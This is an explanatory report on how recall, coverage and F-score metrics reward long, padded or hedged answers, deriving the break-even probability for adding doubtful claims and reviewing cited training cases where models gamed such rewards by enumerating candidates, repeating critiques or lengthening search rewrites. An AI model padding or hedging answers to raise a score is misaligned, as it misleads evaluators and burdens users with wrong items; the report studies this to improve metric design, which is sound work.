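# Gaming recall and coverage metrics through verbosity and enumeration

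## What recall and coverage scores count, and when one more claim raises them

Recall and coverage metrics measure how many of the wanted items a written answer contains, such as facts on a list, findings that a medical note should mention, or points in a marking scheme. Researchers use them to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots, on questions that have no single short answer, and developers use them to train those models. The idea comes from document search, where *recall* meant the share of the relevant documents in a collection that a search returned.

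Scoring an answer by how many wanted items it contains encourages long answers. A writer who does not know which of five names is right can list all five, and a writer who does not know how much detail the marker expects can include everything. Both answers may contain more errors as a result, but many scoring rules still give them higher scores. For the common rules, short algebra gives the exact point at which adding a doubtful claim starts to raise the score.

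### From a text to a score

Nearly all of these metrics follow the same steps. A person or a program breaks a text into small units. A *grader*, now usually a language model, decides whether each unit matches. A formula then turns the decisions into one number. The metrics differ mainly in which text gets broken up.

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?". For each question, an assessor read all the competing systems' answers and listed "nuggets", facts that can be judged either present in an answer or absent from it. The assessor marked the nuggets that a good answer must have as vital, then checked each answer against the list, counting a repeated nugget only once. The list for Reeve had six nuggets, three of them vital. The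 sample answer contained two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3.

Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used a language model for both steps. The answers came from a NIST competition in which systems search a large document collection and write at most 400 words. The model reads the relevant documents in batches, keeps a running list of up to 30 nuggets, labels each one "vital" or "okay", and retains the top 20. Given a second prompt, it labels each nugget as fully, partly or not supported by an answer. The competition's main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support. Variants give half credit for partial support, or count the "okay" nuggets at half weight.

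An answer's recall depends on the nugget list and on who grades the answer against it. In one of their examples, an answer about the part African rulers played in the triangular slave trade fully supports 4 of 9 vital nuggets on the automatic list, a recall of 0.44. NIST assessors edited another machine-made list for the same topic and graded the answer themselves, and it got 1 of 6, or 0.17. Over 45 system runs, the two procedures ranked the systems in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they agreed far less on single answers (0.32), so small differences on one question mean little.

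The other approach starts from the answer. A program splits the answer into *claims*, each a single checkable statement, and the grader counts a claim as supported if it finds backing in an encyclopedia or in web search results. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. Nuggets are specific to the question, come from a wide pool of sources and test relevance, while claims are specific to one response and test correctness. A false statement about something not on the nugget list therefore doesn't change the nugget score, and an omission doesn't change the share of supported claims. Some recent frameworks compute both scores for this reason. *Beyond Precision* (2026), for example, extracts reference facts from documents retrieved for the question, measures how many of them the answer covers, and separately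 checks the answer's own claims against the retrieved evidence.

### Recall, precision and the F-score

Write n for the number of items on the reference list, m for the number of claims in the answer, and h for the number of hits, where a hit is a claim that matches a list item no earlier claim has matched. Then:

recall = h / n

precision = h / m

Recall, or coverage, is the share of wanted items that the text contains. Precision is the share of the text's claims that are wanted. Some metrics use "correct" or "supported" instead of "wanted", and the difference matters. An answer that states only one right fact has perfect precision but poor recall, while a data dump has the reverse.

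The usual compromise is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so an answer cannot get a high F-score on recall alone. A parameter β sets the balance, and values above 1 give recall more weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Putting in the counts simplifies this a good deal:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × h / (β² × n + m)

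When β = 1, F1 = 2h / (n + m), which is twice the number of hits divided by the combined length of the list and the answer.

Van Rijsbergen derived the formula in the 1970s, in the textbook chapter *Evaluation*, from a model of the user, in the form E = 1 − F. In that model, β is the ratio of precision to recall at which the user would accept a small loss in one for an equal gain in the other. At β = 1, the user cares equally about both. As β grows without limit, the F-score approaches recall.

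The same chapter quotes the researcher John Swets, who wrote in 1967 that a good measure would not be "confounded by the relative willingness of the system to emit items". Recall fails this standard because a system can raise it just by emitting more items. The F-score also fails, though less badly. In an experiment in *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), a standard classifier reached an F1 of 58.0% on an artificial dataset of 100,000 examples. Moving only the cut-off above which the classifier labels an example positive raised its F1 to 67.5%, the best possible on that data, without changing how it ranked the examples.

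### The break-even probability

Adding a claim to an answer doesn't change n, and it either leaves h the same or raises it by one, so recall never falls, whatever the claim is. This assumes that the grader doesn't withdraw credit already given. An answer that gives the number of planets as eight and later as nine, for example, might lose credit it had already received. Unless a new claim contradicts an earlier one, plain recall gives a writer no reason to stop adding claims.

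Voorhees rejected recall as a final score because a system that returned the whole document collection would score perfectly on every question. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) apply the same reasoning to training. Their models must name the passages of a long document that bear on a question. Rewarding recall alone would teach a model to name every passage, so they used an F-score with β = 2.

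Adding a claim can lower other scores. Suppose a further claim has probability p of being a hit. The *break-even probability* is the value of p at which adding the claim leaves the expected score unchanged. Adding a claim with a higher p raises the expected score. For recall, the expected gain is p/n, which is positive for every p above zero, so the break-even probability is zero.

Next take a rule that gives a points for a hit and deducts c points for a miss. The expected gain is p × a − (1 − p) × c, and it is positive when

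p > c / (a + c)

If a wrong claim subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, another claim raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. If a correct claim adds one point and a wrong one subtracts a quarter of a point, the break-even probability is 0.2, the same as the chance of guessing correctly among five options at random. Several national exams have used similar deductions, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

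*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the scoring rule in the test question. The instruction would be to answer only if more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Putting those values into the formula gives a break-even probability of t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey grade that way. A recall score over a reference list also has a threshold of zero, and one answer can include as many guesses as will fit.

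The F-score takes one more step. Before the new claim, the score is (1 + β²) × h / (β²n + m). Afterwards m has gone up by one for certain, and h has gone up by p on average, so the expected score is (1 + β²) × (h + p) / (β²n + m + 1). The second expression exceeds the first when p × (β²n + m) > h, which is to say when

p > h / (β²n + m) = F / (1 + β²)

where F is the answer's current Fβ. For F1 the break-even probability is half the current score, and for F2 it is a fifth. The derivation takes the reference list as fixed.

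Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the corresponding rule for classifiers whose probabilities are accurate. To maximize F1, a classifier should label an item positive if and only if its probability is at least half of the best F1 achievable. Their rule uses the best score and the derivation above uses the current one, but both stop adding claims at the same point. If an answer is built by adding candidate claims from most to least likely, its expected score rises while the next claim's probability is above F/2 and peaks where the two meet. At that peak, the current score is the best score. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extended the theorem to any β, for which the threshold is F/(1 + β²) in the usual notation. Chzhen's version of the F-score leaves out the factor 1 + β², so the threshold there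 equals the score itself.

Because no F-score exceeds 1, a claim never needs to be more than 50% likely to be correct to be worth adding under F1, or more than 20% likely under F2. Voorhees's pilot used β = 5, which Voorhees called arbitrary. The threshold would then be at most 1/26, or just under 4%, if claims could be counted. But the assessors found it unworkable to count everything a response asserted, so Voorhees used length as a rough stand-in. Each correct nugget added 100 characters to an answer's allowance, and if the answer ran over, its precision was the allowance divided by its length. With β = 5, the penalty for length is mild. The Reeve answer, with a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters, scores 0.675 if it stays within the allowance and 0.627 at 1,200 characters. If those 1,200 characters include the missing vital nugget, it scores 0.93.

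The choice of β also determined which system ranked first. The top two systems in the pilot averaged 936 and 1,121 characters per answer. At lower values of β, a system that averaged 165 characters moved from fourth place to first.

The threshold for adding a claim is also lowest for the weakest answers. An answer with an F1 of 0.8 should add only claims that are at least 40% likely to be correct, whereas one with an F1 of 0.2 gains from claims that are 11% likely. Lipton and colleagues show that if a classifier has no information to separate the items, and each has the same small probability b of being positive, the F1-optimal policy is to label everything positive. After k such guesses, half the expected F1 is b × k / (n + k), which is always below b, so the next guess always raises the expected F1. Their example is labelling biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 subjects. When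 a classifier has lost the features it needs to recognise a rare label, and the final score averages F1 over labels, the best policy is to apply that label frequently, which they call far from desirable. A model that cannot tell which items are on a reference list is in much the same position.

### A worked example

In this example, a reference list has 10 items and an answer makes 6 claims, 5 of which match. The answer's recall is 0.5, its precision is 0.83 and its F1 is 0.625. The writer then adds 8 guesses, each with a 25% chance of matching a new item, and 2 of them match, which is the expected number.

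| Score | 6 claims, 5 hits | 14 claims, 7 hits | Break-even probability at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.543 | 0.648 | 0.11 |
| F1 | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.31 |
| Plus 1 per hit, minus 1 per miss | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.83 |

The guesses are correct 25% of the time, which is above the break-even probability for F2 but below the one for F1. The same padding therefore raises F2 by 0.1 and lowers F1 by 0.04. A benchmark that reports F2 would rank the padded answer above the original, while one that reports F1 would rank it below. A reader who saw only one of these scores would not learn that six of the eight additions were wrong.

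If the guesses are independent, F2 rises when at least one of the eight is correct, which happens about 90% of the time. F1 rises only when at least three are correct, which happens about 32% of the time. So even under F1, padding will sometimes raise the score on a particular question, and the loss shows up only in the average over many questions.

The rule F/(1 + β²) assumes that precision and recall count the same hits, but many metrics for long answers count them differently. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for medical notes where recall is the share of reference claims that the note contains, while precision is the share of the note's claims that follow from the underlying conversation. A true but trivial statement can then raise precision without changing recall. Suppose that the writer in the example above adds 8 true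 statements, none of them on the list. If precision and recall counted the same hits, F1 would drop from 0.625 to 0.42. With the split definition, assuming that the 5 matching claims were also the only supported ones, precision rises to 13/14, recall stays at 0.5, and F1 rises to 0.65. Under such a metric, adding any claim that is more likely to be supported than the answer's current average will help, even if the claim is of no interest to the reader. F1@K uses no reference list and treats recall as full once an answer has K supported claims, so trivial true statements can also raise it until the answer reaches K.

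### When the score becomes a training reward

If a score used to rank finished systems favours long answers, wordy models rank too high, but a careful reader can allow for that. Using the score as a training reward changes the model itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over many prompts, any habit that raises the score tends to become more common, even if nobody intended it.

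*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a common version in which the training signal for an answer is its score minus the average score of its group. Suppose the group is the two answers in the table. Under F2 the average is 0.596, so the padded answer gets a signal of +0.05 and the short one −0.05, and the model shifts towards padding. Under F1 the padded answer gets −0.02 and the short one +0.02, so the model shifts less strongly, and towards the short answer. This trial and error favours whichever answer scores higher, so the model doesn't have to calculate the break-even probability.

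These scores used to be practical for benchmarks but too slow for training, since one widely used claim checker took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds and let them train directly on such a score. Rewarding precision alone made the answers much shorter, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty and both can have perfect precision. Also rewarding the number of correct facts removes that shortcut, but a model can still raise its score by adding many true statements that are off topic.

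In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that developers cannot measure what they really want, so they train on a proxy, a score that roughly tracks it. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the proxy score without achieving the developers' goal. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. They rank exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

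### Telling gaming from useful length

Longer answers can be better simply because they contain more. Across the systems in Pradeep and colleagues' competition, recall of vital nuggets generally rose with answer length. This correlation alone cannot show whether longer answers say more of what matters or are padded until some of the text matches a nugget, since either would produce it. But answers of equal length also differed widely in how many vital nuggets they contained, which suggests that some systems used their words much better than others.

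Added length counts as gaming when it raises the recall or coverage score but not an independent measure of accuracy or usefulness. If both rise, the added length is justified. This test is somewhat broader than the strictest definitions of reward hacking, which require the true objective to get worse. It also includes cases where the objective stays the same, because readers still have to get through the extra text.

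In the worked example, the result of the test depends on what the answer is for. The padded version contains two more of the wanted items. A researcher who wants leads and will check each one anyway may be better off with it, but a patient reading a list of possible diagnoses, half of them wrong, probably isn't. F2 is the same in both situations, so deciding between the versions requires measuring something else, such as whether readers end up with the right belief or how many false statements they have to weed out.

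The second measure must also not share the flaws of the first. A score based on which of two answers a judge prefers may also go up with padding. Human raters often take length as a sign of thoroughness, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns to do the same. Adding another average over many claims isn't enough either. Wanner and colleagues give the example of a long answer to how many planets the solar system has. If the answer leaves out the number eight or replaces it with nine, precision and recall both stay high, because the one claim that answers the question is a small fraction of the total. They built 6,733 test cases by having a model remove or falsify the key fact in an answer, and a standard precision score dropped by only about 5 to 7% when the fact was false. Checking whether the main question was answered correctly would catch these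 cases.

Published gains in factuality are not always reproduced. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for training models to be more factual and compared them under the same conditions. Apart from two isolated gains on long answers, no method did significantly better than the untrained base model on any of four test sets. They attributed this to rewards that favoured format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance. One of the five, FLAME, trains on factual precision. In the reproduction, its factuality score on biographies was 54.2, above the published 47.9. But its *win rate*, a measure of helpfulness, was 37.7%, against a published 51.2%. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its answer to that of an ordinarily trained model. The reproduction had to use a different judge and different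 reward models, which may explain part of the gap. A judge that favours long answers could explain more of it if the factual model wrote less.

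## Listing many possibilities so that one of them matches

A model that is unsure of an answer can give its best candidate or list several. If the grader gives credit for any match and doesn't penalize wrong answers, every candidate with some chance of being right raises the expected score, however unlikely it is, so listing them all is the better policy.

This report uses three terms for the resulting habits. *Enumeration* means giving many distinct items, such as twenty side effects of a drug when the reference list has six. *Hedging* means giving several incompatible answers to one question, such as "Canberra or Sydney" for the capital of Australia. *Repetition* means giving one item many times. Enumeration raises the score when items that don't match the reference carry little or no penalty, and hedging raises it when the grader doesn't require the writer to choose one answer. Repetition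 raises it only if the grader counts the same item more than once, so removing duplicates stops repetition but not enumeration or hedging.

Suppose a question has one right answer and a model considers five names equally likely. Its expected score depends on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Names one | Names two | Names all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit if the answer contains the right name | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
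| F1 over the names given | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Credit only for a single, correct name | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

F1 reduces the benefit of hedging but doesn't remove it. An answer with k names, one of them right, has an F1 of 2/(k + 1). With five equally likely candidates, listing all five therefore always scores 1/3, while guessing one scores 1 a fifth of the time, for an average of 1/5. When the candidates are not equally likely, adding the second name still raises the expected F1 if it is more than half as likely as the first. Only the last of the three rules makes a single best guess the best policy.

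### Answers that only have to contain the reference

Developers often train models on short factual questions because a program can check the answers by comparing strings. *Exact match* gives credit only if the answer equals the reference, so it rejects "the city of Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra". Some developers therefore use *cover exact match*, which gives credit if the reference appears anywhere in the answer, but this also accepts "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne".

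*R1-Searcher* (2025) compared these two rewards with a word-level F1 while training a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search engine. Under cover exact match, the model often wrote long answers that contained the right one along with extraneous information. F1 gave the best final results on three sets of multi-step reasoning questions. It also led to longer responses than either alternative, presumably because a response includes the reasoning and searches as well as the answer. Total length would therefore have been a poor sign of padding here, and a developer would have to measure the final answer separately.

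*ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to search by having another language model play the search engine, reports the same problem with a reward it calls exact match. The model wrote excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one. A strict exact match would give such answers zero, so the check probably accepted any answer that contained the reference. The remedy was again a word-level F1, which counts shared words as hits. If the reference is "Marie Curie", a list of five scientists with two-word names scores 4/12, or 0.33. This rule also penalizes harmless words, so "The answer is Marie Curie" scores only 4/7, or 0.57.

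*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) examines the strategies that human test takers commonly use when they are unsure how to answer medical questions graded by a program. One of its sample answers is "Guillain-Barré syndrome". A program that only checked for that phrase would also accept a list of every disease that causes sudden weakness.

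The obvious remedy is to charge for length, and Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, tested it. They too were training a search model, and their first reward was the share of the reference's tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in the answer. The model responded by adding a lot of irrelevant text. They then subtracted a penalty:

penalty = 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), with the logarithm kept between 0 and 4

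Answers became much shorter, but the model switched to listing candidates within the length that the penalty allowed. An answer isn't penalized until it is more than eight times as long as the reference, so when the reference is one name, the model can list about eight without penalty. Each doubling after that subtracts 0.2 from the score, up to a maximum of 0.8. An answer of any length that contains the whole reference therefore still earns at least 0.2, while a short wrong answer that shares no tokens with the reference earns nothing.

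Their third reward replaced string comparison with a larger language model, which gave 1 if the answer agreed with the reference and 0 if it did not. This reward did better than the plain recall reward by 34.71 points and the penalised one by 19.48. The size of those gains is uncertain because the same judge model seems to have provided both the training reward and the measurement. The qualitative finding is more solid because the long answers and the lists were visible in the model's output. Wu and colleagues nevertheless used token recall for their main comparison with other methods, so a higher score there could reflect longer answers rather than better ones.

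### Graders that ask for one answer

Benchmarks of short factual questions have mostly moved to graders that read the whole answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the best known of these benchmarks, SimpleQA, in which a language model labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one example from the grader's instructions, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect even though it includes both right names. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces the underlying rule, which allows hedging and guessing if the answer includes the full reference and "contains no incorrect information or contradictions". A false statement is therefore still incorrect if it begins with "I think". A shorter version of the instructions in *Cortex* (2026) also marks any answer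 that adds a false claim as incorrect.

This wording is clear about Susan but less clear about "Canberra or Sydney", which does not assert that Sydney is the capital. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, gives a rule for such answers. When an answer mentions several candidates, the grader marks the one it eventually commits to. If it never commits to one, the answer counts as not attempted.

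Plain accuracy is the same whether an uncommitted answer counts as incorrect or as not attempted, since neither earns a point. The distinction matters when a benchmark also reports accuracy on attempted questions only, because skipping hard questions raises that figure. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports both, and notes that guessing is the best strategy for plain accuracy, while accuracy on attempted questions encourages hedging. Its "hedging rate" is the share of questions not attempted, so a high value doesn't mean that a model lists several answers. The leaderboard also reports the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. This works like the F1 score of a list in which the questions are the wanted items, so a guess raises it on average when the guess's probability of being right is more than half the current score.

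Evaluators can also ask for the behaviour they want. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, explains on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it tells each model the task is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and asks for its "single best guess". This discourages both lists and refusals. It makes the comparison fairer as a test of knowledge, but it can't show what a model would do for a user who gave no such instruction.

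Questions with several right answers are harder to protect from this tactic, because a list is the expected format. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 research tasks, most of which have an exact answer that takes work to find, such as every US state below a certain road fatality rate in given years. The main score is F1. Tasks with a single answer are scored more strictly, so answering "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup fails outright, although ordinary F1 would give it 0.67.

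They also count responses that contain the complete correct set plus at least one wrong extra, which they call the hedging failure. For models from late 2025, the share ranged from 1.9% to 11.7%. The figures are hard to compare as they stand, because a model can only make this error after finding every correct item, and weak models seldom do. Dividing by the number of complete answers gives a better idea of how often a model that had everything it needed went on adding:

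| Model | Exact set | Complete set plus extras | Extras as a share of complete answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 High Reasoning | 59.4% | 6.6% | 10% | 73.2 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 21% | 66.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 1.9% | 13% | 22.2 |

By this measure, Claude 4.5 Haiku is about as prone to extras as the leader, although it had the lowest raw rate of the ten models tested, and o3 Deep Research stands out more than it did by raw rate.

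None of these columns distinguishes a hedge from an honest mistake. A model that lists Pluto among the planets may be confident that it is one. To tell the difference, an evaluator would need the model's estimate of how likely each item is to be correct, or a second run with a heavier penalty for wrong items, to see whether the model drops them. The count also excludes padded lists that still miss a correct item. Gupta and colleagues write that F1 "strictly penalizes" agents that output large numbers of guesses. That is too strong for weak models, because even unlikely guesses are worth adding when F1 is low.

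### Critiques under a recall reward, then under F1

A *reward model* scores another model's answers during training. Some reward models write critiques of two answers before choosing the better one. With only two options, such a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even in leading models, so they added a reward for critiques that resembled those written by people.

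The first version measured recall, meaning how many of the points in the human critique also appeared in the model's. The model learned to write too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

A test on fixed texts had not revealed this problem. Before training, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and checked which similarity score best matched the labels. Recall did best, matching 94% of them, against 86% for F1 with the same grader and the same extraction of points. In the cheaper set-up they finally chose, recall and F1 tied at 86%. The critiques came from models that had not yet trained on the score, so few would have been written to exploit it, and a score that is accurate on such texts can still be a bad reward.

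The researchers switched to F1, and the reward model outperformed one trained only on its choices. With longer training, however, the model began repeating the same critiques. Its responses became very long, and the critique reward rose while the accuracy of its choices fell.

Repetition should lower F1, since a duplicate lengthens the answer and matches nothing new, but it can raise F1 if the grader computes precision over all the critiques, duplicates included. Suppose the human critique makes four points and the model makes six, two of which match. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. If the model now writes each matching critique four times, eight of its twelve critiques match, so precision rises to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. This reward counted a critique as good when its F1 exceeded 0.5, so copying alone would be enough to pass. Wang and colleagues do not say exactly how the duplicates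 raised the reward, and a second model that learned to predict the critique reward may have contributed. They responded by instructing the grader to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for either episode, so it is unclear how much damage was done or how fully the instruction repaired it.

In both versions, the model could receive the critique reward only when its final choice was correct. A separate experiment suggests that this condition helps. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trains models to answer questions about long documents, and combines a reward for the right final answer with a rubric reward that the model can partly earn by naming the right entities. Normally only correct answers receive the rubric reward. When every answer could receive it, the average benchmark score dropped from 59.0 to 57.1, and scores on two of the tests fell by about five points. Both parts of the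 reward were lower during training, but their sum was higher because wrong answers now earned some reward too. The paper attributes the drop to the model listing entities from the document that resembled those in the rubric. The reward curves are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show what the model wrote.

Rewarding only correct final answers means that a model gets no partial credit for a list attached to a wrong one. But it doesn't penalize extra items when the final answer is right, and the repeated critiques show that a model can still exploit this.

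### Emotion words that merge into one

Even an F-score can leave extra items unpenalized if the metric merges items before counting them. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a short video, without limiting it to a fixed set of words. Because "happy" and "joyful" should count as the same answer, the standard metric for this task first reduces words to a base form, then merges synonyms, then groups related emotions using "emotion wheels", charts that sort fine shades of feeling under broad headings. It computes precision and recall only after these steps, and averages the F-score over five wheels.

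When this metric became the reward, the model produced long lists of emotion words. The metric merges words for the same feeling, so the model can add a second one without a penalty. That word may also fall into a different group on one of the wheels and match a label that the first word missed. A word for a different and wrong emotion still lowers precision, so this works only with near-synonyms.

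The remedy was to multiply the reward by a penalty based on the number of predicted words before any merging. The penalty applies only if the model predicts more words than there are true labels. With p predicted words and t true labels, the options for the penalty were as follows.

| Penalty | Multiplier | 6 words, 3 labels | 12 words, 3 labels | 2 words, 1 label | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
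| P1 | 1 / (p − t + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 67.44 |
| P2 | t / p | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| P3 | log t / log p | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0 | 68.05 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |

Six words that perfectly cover three true emotions would thus keep between a quarter and three fifths of their reward. All three penalties ended the overlong lists. The strictest, P1, also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend P2 or P3. They describe P3 as the loosest, which is true for long lists of labels but not for short ones. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so for a video with one true label, P3 removes the entire reward from any answer of two or more words.

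The extra words added little to the test score. Before reinforcement learning the model scored 62.52. Training without a penalty added 5.87 points, and training with P3 added 5.53, so the model kept about 94% of the gain when it had to be brief. A revised version, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports the same scores except for P1, which rises slightly to 67.60. The test uses the same merging metric as the reward, so it doesn't show whether people would find the shorter lists more accurate. The shorter lists are easier to read, though, and the model produces them faster.

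### Search queries that cover several meanings

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes hedging in a commercial product, TikTok's video search. When someone searches just after watching a video, a language model rewrites the query using that video as context, and the search engine uses the rewrite as an extra signal. Nobody knows the ideal rewrite, so the reward is based on user behaviour. The search engine's relevance model scores the rewrite against videos that users clicked, videos that they ignored and a few random ones. The reward goes up as the scores for clicked videos rise relative to the others.

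During a pilot, the rewriter began adding clauses that listed several things the user might have meant. For the search "jaguar speed", it might mention both the animal and the car. The relevance model has a mild bias towards shared words, and clicked videos typically cover more meanings than ignored ones. The extra meanings therefore slightly raised the scores of clicked videos and barely changed those of ignored ones.

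A second flaw hid the growth in length. The system cuts rewrites off at 30 tokens, and the relevance model scored only what was left after the cut. A rewrite that would have run far past the limit therefore received the same reward as one that ended at it. More and more rewrites hit the limit while all the reward figures kept improving. The team noticed only because it was also tracking average length and the share of rewrites cut off.

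The repair multiplies the reward by (25 / length)^0.05 for rewrites longer than 25 tokens, and by 0.98 for rewrites that hit the limit. Both factors are very mild, so a rewrite that reaches 30 tokens and gets cut off loses just under 3% of its reward. To test the repair, Wen and colleagues trained two candidates on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
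|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Average relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Overall reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

A 3% penalty could have such a large effect because training compares rewrites of the same query. The model samples 30 rewrites and learns to prefer the two best over the two worst, so a small difference can decide which rewrites count as best or worst.

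The increase in overall reward means little because it is about the size of the penalty that the shorter rewrites avoid. The increase in relevance to clicked videos is more interesting because that figure has no length term, but it does not quite fit the explanation above, in which extra clauses were supposed to raise relevance. The clauses may have helped until the model added too many, or one pair of training runs may be too few to tell. The relevance figure also comes from the same model that the rewriter had been exploiting. In live tests, users had to correct their searches less often with the rewriter in place, but those tests covered the whole system and did not isolate the effect of the penalty.

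Tracking length later proved useful. Over the next five months, the team trained 20 weekly candidates and rejected four. Three of the four had acceptable rewards and failed only on measures such as length, cut-offs or the predictability of the text.

### When the user wants a list

Users often need a list, so giving one isn't always a way of avoiding a decision. A doctor who asks for a *differential diagnosis* wants the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, including some that are probably not the cause. Forcing the model to choose one would throw away information. The same is true for a programmer looking for possible causes of a crash, or a lawyer looking for cases that might be relevant. For these users, the score has to measure how good the list is.

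A common metric is *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the correct item is among the first k entries. Unlike plain recall, it limits the length of the list. But wrong entries within that limit carry no penalty, so a system that wants the best score should always list k items. If k is ten, a system that offers two well-chosen diagnoses will tend to score lower than one that always offers ten. Large values of k also inflate every system's score. Picking at random from 50 conditions gives a top-1 accuracy of 2% and a top-10 accuracy of 20%.

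Suppose four conditions could explain a patient's symptoms, with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The expected scores for different answers are:

| Score | Most likely condition only | All four, likeliest first | All four, likeliest last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-4 accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*Reciprocal rank* gives one point if the correct item is first, half a point if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on. Unlike top-k accuracy and F1, it rewards putting the list in a sensible order. Adding entries to the end of the list still doesn't lower the score, so reciprocal rank also needs a limit on list size or a penalty for longer lists. A benchmark that uses it should at least report the average number of entries next to the score.

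Asking for a probability with each entry solves most of the problem. One rule doubles the probability that the system gave to the correct condition, then subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it stated. The Brier score, long used for weather forecasts, is a version of this rule. In the example, stating the true probabilities scores 0.345 on average, giving all four conditions 25% scores 0.25, and putting 100% on the likeliest scores 0. The system gets its highest expected score by stating the probabilities it believes. Adding a condition that it considers impossible doesn't help either, because the honest probability for that condition is zero. Under this rule, "Canberra or Sydney" is a legitimate answer if the model says how likely it thinks each one is.

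Whether an entry belongs on a list that a busy person has to read depends on its value as well as its probability. If c is the burden of checking for a condition and v is the benefit of catching it in time, a condition with probability p belongs on the list when p × v is greater than c. A 3% chance of a disease that is fatal without prompt treatment may pass this test while a 20% chance of a harmless one fails. The usual unweighted forms of recall, top-k accuracy and F1 count the two conditions equally.

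## Longer answers under rubric rewards

A program can score a list of possible diagnoses against the correct diagnosis, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no single right answer. Someone who asks how to treat a sprained ankle wants a few paragraphs of advice, and many different answers would work. To train models on such questions, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and reward the model for the criteria its answer meets.

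### From criteria to a reward

Suppose the rubric for the ankle question has four criteria, and a model writes a short answer and a longer one. A grader marks each answer yes or no on every criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends ice for 15 to 20 minutes at a time | 3 | no | yes |
| Lists at least two signs that call for an X-ray | 7 | no | yes |
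| Contains no incorrect medical statement | 5 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria that got a yes, divided by the weight of all the criteria:

reward = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and gᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some rubrics also describe faults, such as "Is overly verbose", and give them negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that credits an answer for each fault it avoids:

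reward = (Σ wᵢgᵢ over wanted features + Σ |wᵢ|(1 − gᵢ) over faults) / Σ |wᵢ|

Other developers subtract the weight of each fault and divide by the positive weights alone. For any one prompt, the two versions rank answers the same way, unless the program sets negative scores to zero.

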